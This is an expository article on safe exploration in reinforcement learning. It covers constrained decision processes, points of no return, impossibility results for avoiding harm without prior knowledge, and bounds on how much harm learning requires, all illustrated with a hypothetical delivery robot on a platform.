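# Learning what is unsafe without first experiencing harm

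## How an agent can need experience of harm in order to avoid it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot or a piece of software) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that score well. To improve, it must explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad trial in a video game loses the agent a few points, but on a physical machine or near people it can cause a catastrophe, meaning harm that no later action can repair.

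Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar behaviour to learn from it, while keeping every policy (rule for choosing actions) along the way within a stated safety requirement. An agent that learns only from its own experience has to take a harmful action to find out that it is harmful, even though it must not take that action.

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels across a raised platform from a lift to shelves. Its instruments measure its position and speed, and it earns a point for each parcel. A fall from the platform would wreck it, but it has never reached the edge, and its readings don't show where the floor ends.

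### States, costs and budgets

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position and speed. An action is a motor command. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function scores each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

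A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c, which says how unsafe a state or action is, and a budget d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting problem as one of the most popular in the field:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

A designer could subtract a large penalty for falling from the reward instead of tracking cost separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons for keeping them separate. A violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable during training, and may not fit a smooth penalty. These reasons are not quite decisive, because *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal behaviour safe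 as well, and any larger penalty also works. In principle, then, a single reward can represent both the task and safety. But the theorem concerns the optimal controller, not how the robot learns it. Even a penalty of a million points does not change the robot's behaviour until the robot has fallen or has learned about the penalty in some other way.

### Two things the robot may not know

The robot may not know which states are harmful, or it may not know which actions lead to them. Researchers have studied each kind of ignorance separately.

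*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a Mars rover that knows exactly where each move will put it but not which ground is safe. At the start, the rover cannot certify any state as safe, so the paper has to assume that it already knows a set of safe starting states. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) considers the opposite case, an agent that knows the constraint but not the dynamics. The paper has to assume a rough prior model that gives, for each action, a set of possible next states that is sure to contain the true one.

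The distinction matters because each problem requires different information. A floor plan would show the robot where the edge is, while a braking test in an empty yard would measure how far its wheels slide on a wet floor. Sometimes nobody has written down the constraint, so the agent must learn that too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses this situation.

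### The point of no return

Suppose the robot's brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. From speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres. If it is moving towards the edge at that speed from 1.5 metres away, no command can keep it from going over, even though it is still upright, undamaged and on the platform, and its cost so far is zero.

In control theory, the states on the safe side of this line form the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one way of acting avoids failure for all time. Outside the kernel, failure is unavoidable even if it hasn't happened yet. Massiani and colleagues point out that a rule forbidding failure states at each step is therefore insufficient, because the agent can obey it until obeying becomes impossible. The kernel also depends on both of the unknowns above. If water on the floor halves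 the braking, the stopping distance doubles to 4 metres, and a robot 3 metres from the edge can no longer stop in time, even though its position and speed haven't changed.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A spaceship hovers over ground that pulls on it more strongly as it descends. The ship has five states, and state 5 is a crash. It can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself drop. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable, but in state 3 only one action keeps the ship from eventually crashing, and the ship can never climb back to states 1 or 2. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed but cannot avoid it.

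When outcomes are random, the definition of viability must include a probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that the agent be able to avoid failure with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a state is unviable if failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability.

The evidence that an action was unsafe reaches the learner late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) use a cost that is 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and they note that no intermediate cost arrives beforehand. The robot that crosses the 2-metre line at 2 metres per second therefore gets the same zero as a robot parked by the lift. The cost of 1 is assigned to the last action, but the mistake was made earlier, and by then no action could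 have prevented the harm.

### Three strengths of safety requirement

"Safe" can mean that the expected total cost of a run stays under a budget, that the cost stays under a limit at every step, or that no catastrophe ever happens. These are three of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues list.

Suppose a fall counts as 1 unit of harm and each step of scraping along a wall counts as 0.02. The designers set a harm budget of 0.1 per run, without discounting. A fast policy passes close to the edge and falls in one run out of twenty, but causes no other harm. A slow policy never falls, but it scrapes along the wall for ten steps in every run.

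| Requirement | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a run at most 0.1 | Met (0.05) | Broken (0.20) |
| Cost of every step at most 0.05 | Broken in one run out of twenty | Met (0.02) |
| No fall, ever | Broken | Met |

Judged only by the budget, the fast policy is acceptable and the slow one is not. Yet the fast policy has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of completing a hundred runs without a fall. Discounting can let even riskier policies fit the budget. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts as only about 0.049 (0.99³⁰⁰), so a policy that is certain to fall then is also acceptable.

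Totals can also hide violations when costs can be negative. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) give an example of 100 episodes in which the cost alternates between −1 and +1, and any positive cost is a violation. The costs sum to zero, although half of the episodes violate the limit. They therefore count only the positive costs, so that safe steps cannot cancel out unsafe ones.

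A budget can still enforce a stricter requirement if the designer chooses it carefully. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number below a small δ keeps the probability below δ too. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea in a cost function that, over a run of T + 1 steps, assigns 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step. If the expected undiscounted sum is at most zero, the chance of ever being unsafe is at most δ. However, a low chance of ever being unsafe does not guarantee an equally low expected number of unsafe steps. A robot that spends fifty steps in a forbidden zone in one run out of a hundred has a 1% chance of being unsafe but averages half an unsafe step per run. For a fall that ends the run, the two figures are equal, so a budget of 0.1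 allows a fall in one run out of ten.

Zhang and Guo set the budget to zero. Since their costs are never negative, this rules out any violation by the policy that training is meant to produce. It does not rule out violations during training, and they concede that in the early stages an agent in an unknown environment "would inevitably encounter unsafe states". For Yang and colleagues, safe exploration differs from safe reinforcement learning in general because it requires every intermediate policy to be safe as well. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise requires its constraints to hold with probability one even during training.

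Most methods guarantee less. Murali and colleagues observe that existing guarantees mostly hold only after learning has converged, or only on average, and that neither is enough when a single violation can do damage. Their own method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation occurs at any step. A catastrophe is still possible, but δ limits its probability over the robot's whole operating life. With δ = 0.05, on average at most one robot in a fleet of twenty would ever commit a violation, whereas the fast policy would lose nearly the whole fleet within a hundred runs.

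Repetition also explains why a list of permitted actions may not be enough to keep an agent safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example in which the same first action belongs both to a policy that meets a safety level of 0.8 and to one that is certain to end in a trap. The policies differ in which actions come next and how often they are repeated. If each crossing of a strip of floor carries a 1% chance of a fatal skid, an agent has a 99% chance of surviving one crossing but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. In such cases, safety depends on the whole policy and can't be determined by checking single states or actions.

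### The circle

With these definitions the circle can take an exact form. Let a be an action that the agent has never taken in state s.

1. The agent may take a in s only if it knows that the result is acceptable, which means at least that the next state lies inside the viability kernel.
2. Its only evidence about the result is the record of having taken a in s.
3. That record is empty.

The agent is therefore never allowed to take action a, so it never collects any data about a. If it follows this rule, it must stay within what it already knew to be safe, and there may be nothing it knew to be safe. If it goes beyond that, it risks harm.

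Liaw and Plaut (2025) raise the same difficulty in *Learning When Not to Learn*, asking how anyone could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In their model, an agent chooses in each round between committing to a task policy, whose reward can be arbitrarily negative, and abstaining, which always yields zero. Abstaining avoids harm but reveals nothing about what committing would have brought.

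The proof that no algorithm can avoid this problem relies on environments that look identical until the agent takes the fatal action. Wei and colleagues give their agent no prior knowledge of costs or safe actions, so they accept that violations are unavoidable and try to keep the total small. The alternative is to reject step 2 and give the agent evidence from a source other than its own trials.

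### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does not notice

Most learning algorithms don't face the problem of needing to experience harm in order to avoid it, because their theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Liaw and Plaut find this assumption, explicit or implicit, in nearly all work on sequential decisions. It can take the form of a lower bound on rewards, which limits the loss from any single action, a reset of the environment at the end of each episode, or ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other.

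Any of these makes bold exploration acceptable. The algorithm R-max, for instance, treats every transition it does not yet know well as if it gave the largest possible reward, so the robot heads for unexplored floor. This is a sensible way to find the edge in a simulator, where the program puts the robot back by the lift after each fall and the loss averages out to almost nothing over enough episodes. On the real platform, no further episodes follow a fall, so the loss cannot be averaged out.

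Moldovan and Abbeel made this point in a 2011 workshop paper, using a grid of squares of different heights. The agent could drop down any cliff but not climb a steep one. An R-max explorer trapped itself, while an explorer that first checked whether it could reverse each move went on to map the terrain. Their 2012 paper of the same title informally describes an ergodic environment as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and notes that this is not true for a robot helicopter that crashes.

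*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) included safe exploration in its research agenda. It warned that exploring by a coherent plan could do more harm than exploring at random, because an agent would keep following a bad plan. It was still fairly hopeful, noting that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is more pessimistic about environments where destruction always remains possible. It presents its result as a fundamental negative one and concludes that the usual goals for a learning agent are unsuitable in such environments.

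### Model-free is not prior-free

People often confuse lacking a prior with lacking a model. A model-free agent learns values or policies directly, without a component that predicts the next state. A prior-free agent starts with no information about untried actions, whether from assumptions, data, a safe policy or people. Neither property implies the other. R-max, for example, builds a model of its environment but still tries dangerous actions, because the model assumes that unfamiliar actions yield the maximum reward.

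The method of Heim and colleagues shows the reverse combination. For each state and action, it estimates how many viable actions will remain afterwards, without predicting where the action leads. It makes this estimate with a Gaussian process, a statistical tool that infers values at untried points from values at tried ones. The designer can build in prior knowledge, such as a set of actions already known to be safe or an expectation that similar actions are similarly risky. Such knowledge can substantially reduce failures during learning, but there is no guarantee against them until the estimate has converged. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend the method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical", which excludes the delivery robot because it can fall only once.

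## Why experience alone cannot certify an untried action

A cleverer algorithm can't escape this circle by reasoning better about its data or by exploring in a better order. The proof requires only two imaginary worlds that look the same to the robot.

### Two worlds with the same past

The delivery robot has never driven onto the metal plate at the far end of the platform. In the conveyor world, the plate starts a belt that doubles the robot's deliveries from then on. In the shaft world, the plate covers a hole and tips under the robot's weight. The two worlds are otherwise identical, including the random variation in the floor, the brakes and the flow of parcels.

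Any learning algorithm is a rule that turns the history so far (states, actions, rewards and costs) into probabilities for the next action. Let p be the probability that the robot ever drives onto the plate. This probability has to be the same in both worlds:

1. Before the first step, the history is empty in both worlds.
2. Suppose that after t steps, every history without the plate is as likely in one world as in the other. The rule depends only on the history, so it gives the next action the same probabilities in both.
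3. If the next action isn't the plate, both worlds produce the next state, reward and cost with the same probabilities. Histories of t + 1 steps without the plate are therefore equally likely too.
4. This holds for every t, so the chance that the robot has stayed off the plate is always equal in the two worlds, and so is p.

The robot falls with probability p in the shaft world and misses the gain with probability 1 − p in the conveyor world. These probabilities add up to 1, so a designer who limits the risk of a fall to 1% must accept at least a 99% chance of missing the conveyor if there is one, and a designer who allows no risk is certain to miss it.

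More memory, more computing power or a better model of the dynamics won't help, because the proof covers every rule that works from the history. More data of the same kind won't help either, because a million further deliveries across familiar floor would look the same in both worlds. Exploring very rarely only postpones the problem. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of trying the plate each day, p reaches 67% after three years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵). To hold p at 1% over an unlimited lifetime, the daily chances must add up to about 1%, so the robot will almost certainly never try the plate.

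The argument assumes that there is no warning in either world. If the cover over the shaft creaked whenever the robot passed nearby, the robot's histories in the two worlds would differ before any harm occurred. But the robot has never heard a creak followed by a fall, and the creak could just as well come from the belt's motor. The robot can treat the sound as a warning only if it or its designer already has a reason to connect creaking with holes.

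### What a prior adds

The designer may have an opinion about which world is more likely. Let q be the probability that the designer gives to the shaft world, and suppose that the conveyor is worth 100, a fall costs 10,000, and staying off the plate is worth 0. The expected value of trying the plate is then

100(1 − q) − 10,000q

which is positive only if q is below 100/10,100, or about 0.99%.

Ten years of past deliveries leave q unchanged, because Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the world that made the observations more likely, and both worlds made them equally likely. A designer who began at 0.5% expects to gain 49.5 by sending the robot onto the plate. A colleague with the same records who began at 2% expects to lose 102, and keeps the robot away. Both have read the data correctly and differ only in their priors. The higher the stakes, the more precise the prior must be. If a fall meant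 a loss of a million, the threshold would drop to about 0.01%, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the risk of an unfamiliar metal plate that finely.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gets its caution from a prior over all conceivable environments. With a prior this broad, it can never rule out that an event it hasn't yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. When this possibility makes the agent's estimate of its future reward low enough, the agent defers to a mentor. But the prior must also include environments in which the same event brings a lasting benefit. The agent has no observations of the event to support caution, so its caution depends on how the designer weighted and scored the possible outcomes.

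### Heaven or Hell

The delivery robot can stay off the plate and lose only an opportunity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher problem, called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

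Swapping the two labels gives a pair of worlds again. An agent that picks action 1 with probability p ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so its chance of ruin is a half or more in at least one of them. Regret, the gap between what the agent achieved and what a reference policy would have, is then as bad as it could be. If Heaven pays 1 per step, Hell pays 0 and the reference policy goes to Heaven, an agent in Hell falls T − 1 points behind over T steps. An agent that flips a coin loses 499.5 points on average over 1,000 steps, and running longer doesn't reduce its average loss per step.

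Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot succeed here without further assumptions. They sort the assumptions that researchers make into three groups: recoverable errors, prior knowledge and external help. Each group breaks the two-world argument at a different step.

The usual assumption that every error is recoverable rules out a permanent Hell. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to redefine success, comparing the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent has actually reached. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action available there is equally bad. This makes the theorem easier to prove, but it doesn't help a robot stuck at the bottom of a shaft.

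Prior knowledge rules out one of the two worlds. Some researchers assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. Others give it a fully safe policy and periodic resets.

External help makes the histories differ before any harm occurs. If the robot can ask someone who has looked under the plate, it hears "yes" in the conveyor world and "no" in the shaft world. Its rule now receives different inputs in the two worlds, so p no longer has to be the same in both. Plaut and colleagues' agent gets this kind of help by asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations. They describe the agent as having no prior knowledge, but they assume that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar states, and that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Both assumptions give the agent information about untried actions, so strictly speaking it does have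 prior knowledge.

### Why an agent that must eventually do well tries everything

A weaker performance goal would require only that the agent eventually act as well as possible, with no limit on how long it makes mistakes first. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that even this goal leads to disaster.

They study agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and never restart. Let V^π be the discounted future reward that the agent's policy π can expect, given the history so far, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Both are scaled so that a value of 1 means maximal reward forever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

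V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap between its performance and optimal performance on average over time. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision.

This requirement is lenient about traps. V* is measured from wherever the agent is, so a trapped agent counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could inside the trap. The requirement is still very strict overall, because the agent has to succeed in every computable environment.

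The theorem also needs what Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. Maximal rewards may still occur infinitely often, but they can't fill most of the period the agent cares about. Without this assumption, an agent already receiving nearly maximal rewards forever could safely stop exploring.

The proof resembles the two-world argument. Suppose the plate is harmless on most visits, and the robot has driven onto it nine times without any benefit. Some computable world matches the true one through those nine visits, then gives maximal reward forever from the tenth. If the robot keeps having the chance to make a tenth visit but never does, everything it observes fits both worlds. In the second world, the best possible value is 1 at every such chance, while the robot's value stays below 1. The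 gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore make a tenth visit and, by the same reasoning, an eleventh.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable routine of finite length infinitely often from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those routines destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0 each time, the agent's chance of surviving n executions is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. The agent keeps taking this risk because asymptotic optimality penalizes missed gains but not destruction.

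The theorem covers any event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops meeting recognizable situations in which some routine would have a fixed positive chance of causing it. For weakly optimal agents, such situations may still arise, but they can't make up a lasting share of the agent's time. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated". Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

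"Incapacitated" is more open to dispute, because it means only that the agent can no longer destroy itself. For a person or an autopilot, they argue, this would involve a huge loss of ability, since people can harm themselves even with a pen. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also wouldn't suit the delivery robot if someone put a railing around the platform and covered the shaft, because the robot could no longer fall but could still do its job. An agent without such protection would be much worse off, even if it avoided destruction.

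The theorem doesn't set a time limit for the disaster, because an agent can explore less and less often and still explore infinitely often. For example, if it tries the plate with probability 1/t on day t, independently each day, the daily probability falls towards zero but the attempts never stop. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested three asymptotically optimal agents on a grid of 100 cells, in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Averaged over 20 runs, all three did worse than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor, because they explored until they fell into traps. Traps were so common in this grid that the experiment provides little evidence about how long such agents would last in a safer place.

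An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt would lower its expected value. The agent then keeps choosing the action that gives 0.5, even if the other would have given 1 from step 150 onwards.

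They think an agent can reasonably stop exploring when its prior and its past observations suggest that more exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could never be quite sure he wasn't missing something.

### Violations when no safe action is known

So far, a single mistake has been enough to ruin the agent. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) covers milder harm, where an agent can exceed a safety limit, learn from it and carry on. Every state has a cost, which the agent observes only with random noise. The violation at each step is the amount by which the true cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. At least one safe policy exists, but the agent doesn't know any safe actions at the start, so Xiong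 and colleagues say it cannot achieve zero violation.

Some violation is provably unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps its regret low. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every environment, then its expected total violation is at least of order √(ST) in some environment.

The proof uses a set of branching paths that lead to rooms, where the agent stays for the rest of the episode. Room 1 is always safe but gives no reward. Every other room gives a reward of 1 per step. In one environment, all of these rewarding rooms exceed the limit by a small amount Δ. In each of the others, one rewarding room is safe. To earn high rewards, the agent has to find the safe rewarding room if there is one, and it can do so only by spending time in rooms that may be unsafe. When all the rewarding rooms are unsafe, this search leads only to violations.

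Suppose there are 101 rooms and the agent spends 10,000 steps inside them. The proof then sets Δ at 0.05, and each cost reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent divides its time equally among the 100 rooms that give reward, it gets 100 readings from each, whose average has a standard error of 0.1, twice the excess it is trying to detect. With the constants in the proof, an algorithm that meets the condition on regret must accumulate an expected violation of about 15, equivalent to nearly 300 steps in rooms over the limit.

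An agent could avoid the harm by going to room 1 every time. But when a safe paying room exists, its regret would be 2HK/3, sixteen times the theorem's bound. As in the two-world argument, the harm comes from requiring good performance as well as safety.

Xiong and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. It treats every state as safe until the evidence shows otherwise, then avoids the unsafe states and any state from which it might be unable to avoid them. Over long runs, its total violation grows roughly with √T, so running it four times as long only about doubles the total, and the average per step shrinks towards zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee is useful for a machine that sometimes runs slightly too hot, but not for a robot whose first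 violation is a fall.

Safety can also make good performance harder to learn. Xiong and colleagues construct a set of environments in which an unsafe state gives the highest reward, so an agent that ignores safety quickly learns to go there. An agent that has to avoid that state must choose among many options that are almost equally good. In one version of the result, the agent that ignores safety has a regret of order 32 over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Any agent that keeps its expected violations to order 1,000 has a regret of at least order 1,000 in one of the environments. These regrets are measured against different benchmarks, because each agent is compared with the best policy that its own rules allow.

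### How far these results reach

These results rule out guaranteeing both safety and good performance, though either may be easy to guarantee alone. A robot that never leaves familiar floor doesn't fall in either the conveyor world or the shaft world. An agent that tries everything can be asymptotically optimal, even if it has already fallen down the shaft.

Even the robot that stays on familiar floor relies on prior knowledge. Someone had to start it on a safe spot, and it has to assume that floor that held yesterday will hold today. In Heaven or Hell, where the agent knows of no harmless action, even a purely cautious agent has at least a 50% chance of ruin in one of the two worlds. Liaw and Plaut give their agent the option to abstain, which is also prior knowledge, and they prove two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve. Xiong and colleagues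 point out that earlier methods assume a safe action in every state, knowledge of which states can follow each action, or a safe baseline policy. The agent didn't learn any of these facts about the environment by exploring.

The results still allow much ordinary exploration. A diner who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether she will like it, but what she knows about restaurants makes her confident that it won't poison her. She can explore safely because she is uncertain about the reward and not about the harm. Mild harm can also be informative. Plaut and colleagues note that someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, a kind of learning that their model leaves out. But to learn about other meals from a bad one, a person has to assume that they have something in common.

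Finally, these are worst-case results. For every algorithm there is some environment in which it fails, but that environment may be very odd. No real warehouse has a plate that gives maximal reward forever from the tenth visit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter defend their broad range of environments by arguing that the real world isn't a fully observable system with a finite number of states, and they apply their theorem to any agent that cannot exclude a computable environment in advance. But designers can often exclude many environments. If they know that braking distance changes smoothly with speed, they can learn something about braking at an untried 2 metres per second from tests at 1 and 1.5. This assumption rules out every world in which the brakes suddenly fail between 1.5 and 2 metres per second. If the robot is in one of those worlds, however, the slower tests will look normal, and it will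 have no warning before it tries to stop at 2 metres per second.

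## What model-free learning can and cannot do

A model-free agent estimates how much cost follows each action and corrects the estimate as it incurs costs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, write that such an agent would almost certainly visit unsafe regions while learning, which makes it "next to impossible" to avoid violations completely. Yet some model-free methods now guarantee that every policy they use in training stays within the cost limit. The two claims differ because they make different assumptions about what the agent is given before training.

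### How a cost estimate changes

The agent's estimate is a cost value function, written Q_C(s, a). It stands for the total discounted cost that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give a common rule for updating it while the agent is trying to bring its costs down:

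Q_C(s, a) ← Q_C(s, a) + α[c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a)]

Here c is the cost the agent has just received and s′ is the state it has reached. The minimum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with every estimate at zero. It drives a metre, receives no cost and arrives in a state whose estimates are also zero. The expression in brackets comes to 0 + γ × 0 − 0, so the estimate stays at zero. After a million such steps the table still contains only zeros, including the entry for driving off the edge. When the robot first drives off the edge, c is 1, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for that last action rises to 0.5.

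The fall teaches the robot little about its earlier mistake. Suppose the robot is already too close to the edge and moving too fast to stop, so it goes over within a step whether it brakes, coasts or accelerates. If it fell while coasting, its estimates for braking and accelerating are still zero, so the minimum over the three is zero and the action that led to this state still looks harmless. The robot has to fall three times, once with each action, before the estimate for the earlier action can rise. A neural network might need fewer falls because it generalizes to similar states and actions, but it then relies on an assumption about which ones are similar.

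### Starting with high estimates

A designer could instead start the estimates of danger high, so that the robot treats every untried action as dangerous. This prevents the first fall, but it also rules out every action unless someone uses prior knowledge to lower the estimates for actions known to be safe.

Safe experience may not even correct the high estimates. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study a cost estimate b that is 1 if an action leads to unavoidable failure and 0 if the agent can still avoid failure forever. In a deterministic system, the correct b satisfies

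b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min b(s′, a′)

where i(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. In words, an action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. But setting b to 1 everywhere also satisfies the equation. A robot that starts with this estimate can drive around near the lift all day without meeting any evidence against it, because each safe step leads to a state in which every action is supposedly fatal.

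Setting b to 0 everywhere fits a record without failures equally well, so harm-free experience can't distinguish a world where everything is safe from one where everything is fatal. Castellano and colleagues prove that "everything is unsafe" is the only misleading solution to the full equation. Every other solution marks out a region where the agent can stay safe forever. To keep their algorithm from learning the misleading solution, they give it examples they know in advance are safe.

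Discounting can also lower the estimate. With γ = 0.9, a safe step near the lift lowers an estimate of 1 towards 0.9, and further steps lower it more. This works only for actions the robot takes, so somebody still has to permit the first one. Castellano and colleagues add that discounting makes the estimate less accurate. Designers then compensate with cautious thresholds, which restrict exploration further.

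### How much harm learning requires

If the agent begins by treating everything as safe, some harm is unavoidable. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) calculate how much in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. They use a bandit problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions and the situation never changes. After each choice, a damage indicator is 1 if the action did damage and 0 otherwise. Action a does damage with probability μₐ, which the agent doesn't know. An action is unsafe if μₐ is above zero, and the agent permanently drops an action the first time it does damage.

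Exposure is the number of times the agent takes unsafe actions, whether or not damage follows. An action with damage probability μₐ takes 1/μₐ tries on average to do damage for the first time, so

expected exposure ≤ Σ 1/μₐ

where the sum runs over the unsafe actions. With two unsafe actions, whose damage probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the agent makes at most 2 + 10 = 12 unsafe choices on average and suffers at most two damages. It never drops a safe action, because safe actions never do damage.

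| Chance of damage per try | Average tries up to the first damage | Chance that 100 tries show no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% |

A rare hazard does no more damage than a common one before the agent learns to avoid it, but it takes much longer to find. The agent also can't tell when it has found every hazard. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing damage on each try has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 tries. The total harm is finite because the agent is damaged only once by each unsafe action. That may be acceptable if the damage is a scratch, but a robot that falls from the platform can't use what it has learned.

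A more lenient standard makes learning more harmful. If the designers accept any action that does damage at most 10% of the time, one instance of damage no longer proves that an action is unsafe, so the agent has to keep trying it. After every try, Castellano and colleagues test statistically whether the action's record fits a damage probability of 10% much better than a somewhat lower one. Suppose the agent has to tell 10% from 5%, and may wrongly drop an action with a 5% damage probability at most one time in twenty. Their bound is then about 146 tries of each unsafe action. In that many tries, an action just over the limit would do damage about 15 times, compared with once under the strict rule.

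They extend the strict rule to tasks in which damage comes later. The agent keeps a value for each action in each state, starting at zero. The value drops to minus infinity if damage follows, or if every action in the next state already has a value of minus infinity. They prove that the agent finds every unsafe action after a finite expected number of samples. For 20 states with three actions each, a delay of up to three steps and a probability of at least 10% for every possible transition, the bound is about 11,000 samples, though they describe it as loose. Their proof assumes that the agent can sample any state and action it hasn't yet ruled out. This is possible in a simulator, but a physical robot can't start each trial at the edge of the platform, already moving at 2 metres per second.

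### The dangers an agent needs to know about

An agent can avoid some of this harm because it doesn't need to learn about dangerous actions it would never choose. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) starts from a nominal policy, the controller designers would use if they could ignore safety. When this controller chooses an action that isn't permitted, a learned constraint replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

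Suppose the nominal policy is to drive the robot at 1.5 metres per second, but any speed above 1.2 leads to an unavoidable fall. The nearest safe speed is 1.2. If the constraint wrongly permitted 1.4, the robot would choose it over 1.2, because it is closer to 1.5, and fall. If the constraint wrongly permitted 2.5 instead, the robot would still choose 1.2. The robot must therefore learn to exclude speeds above 1.2 and up to 1.8, which are at least as close to 1.5 as 1.2 is. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe call such actions the critical set. They prove that a constraint which permits the best safe action everywhere produces the right behaviour exactly when it excludes the whole critical set.

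In one test, a learner controlled a simulated hovering spaceship for 20 episodes of at most ten steps. Its designers gave it a cautious initial constraint, which it could loosen as it gathered data. The ship failed four times, the last time in episode 15. By the end, the constraint excluded 43% of the viable actions, but this hardly affected the ship's behaviour. Its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the available range on average, and by 10% at most.

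When the nominal policy picked actions at random, the critical set included every action that led out of the viable region, so the learner had to map almost the whole boundary. A good nominal policy therefore reduces the danger the agent has to explore, but does not eliminate it. Massiani and colleagues recommend following the nominal policy during learning because it keeps leading the agent to the critical actions until the agent has excluded them. This is an efficient way to learn, but it relies on the agent failing when it takes the actions it is most inclined to take.

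### Why violations continue

A few failures might be acceptable if the agent then stayed safe, but in practice agents often keep violating their safety limits long after they have received plenty of evidence about what is unsafe.

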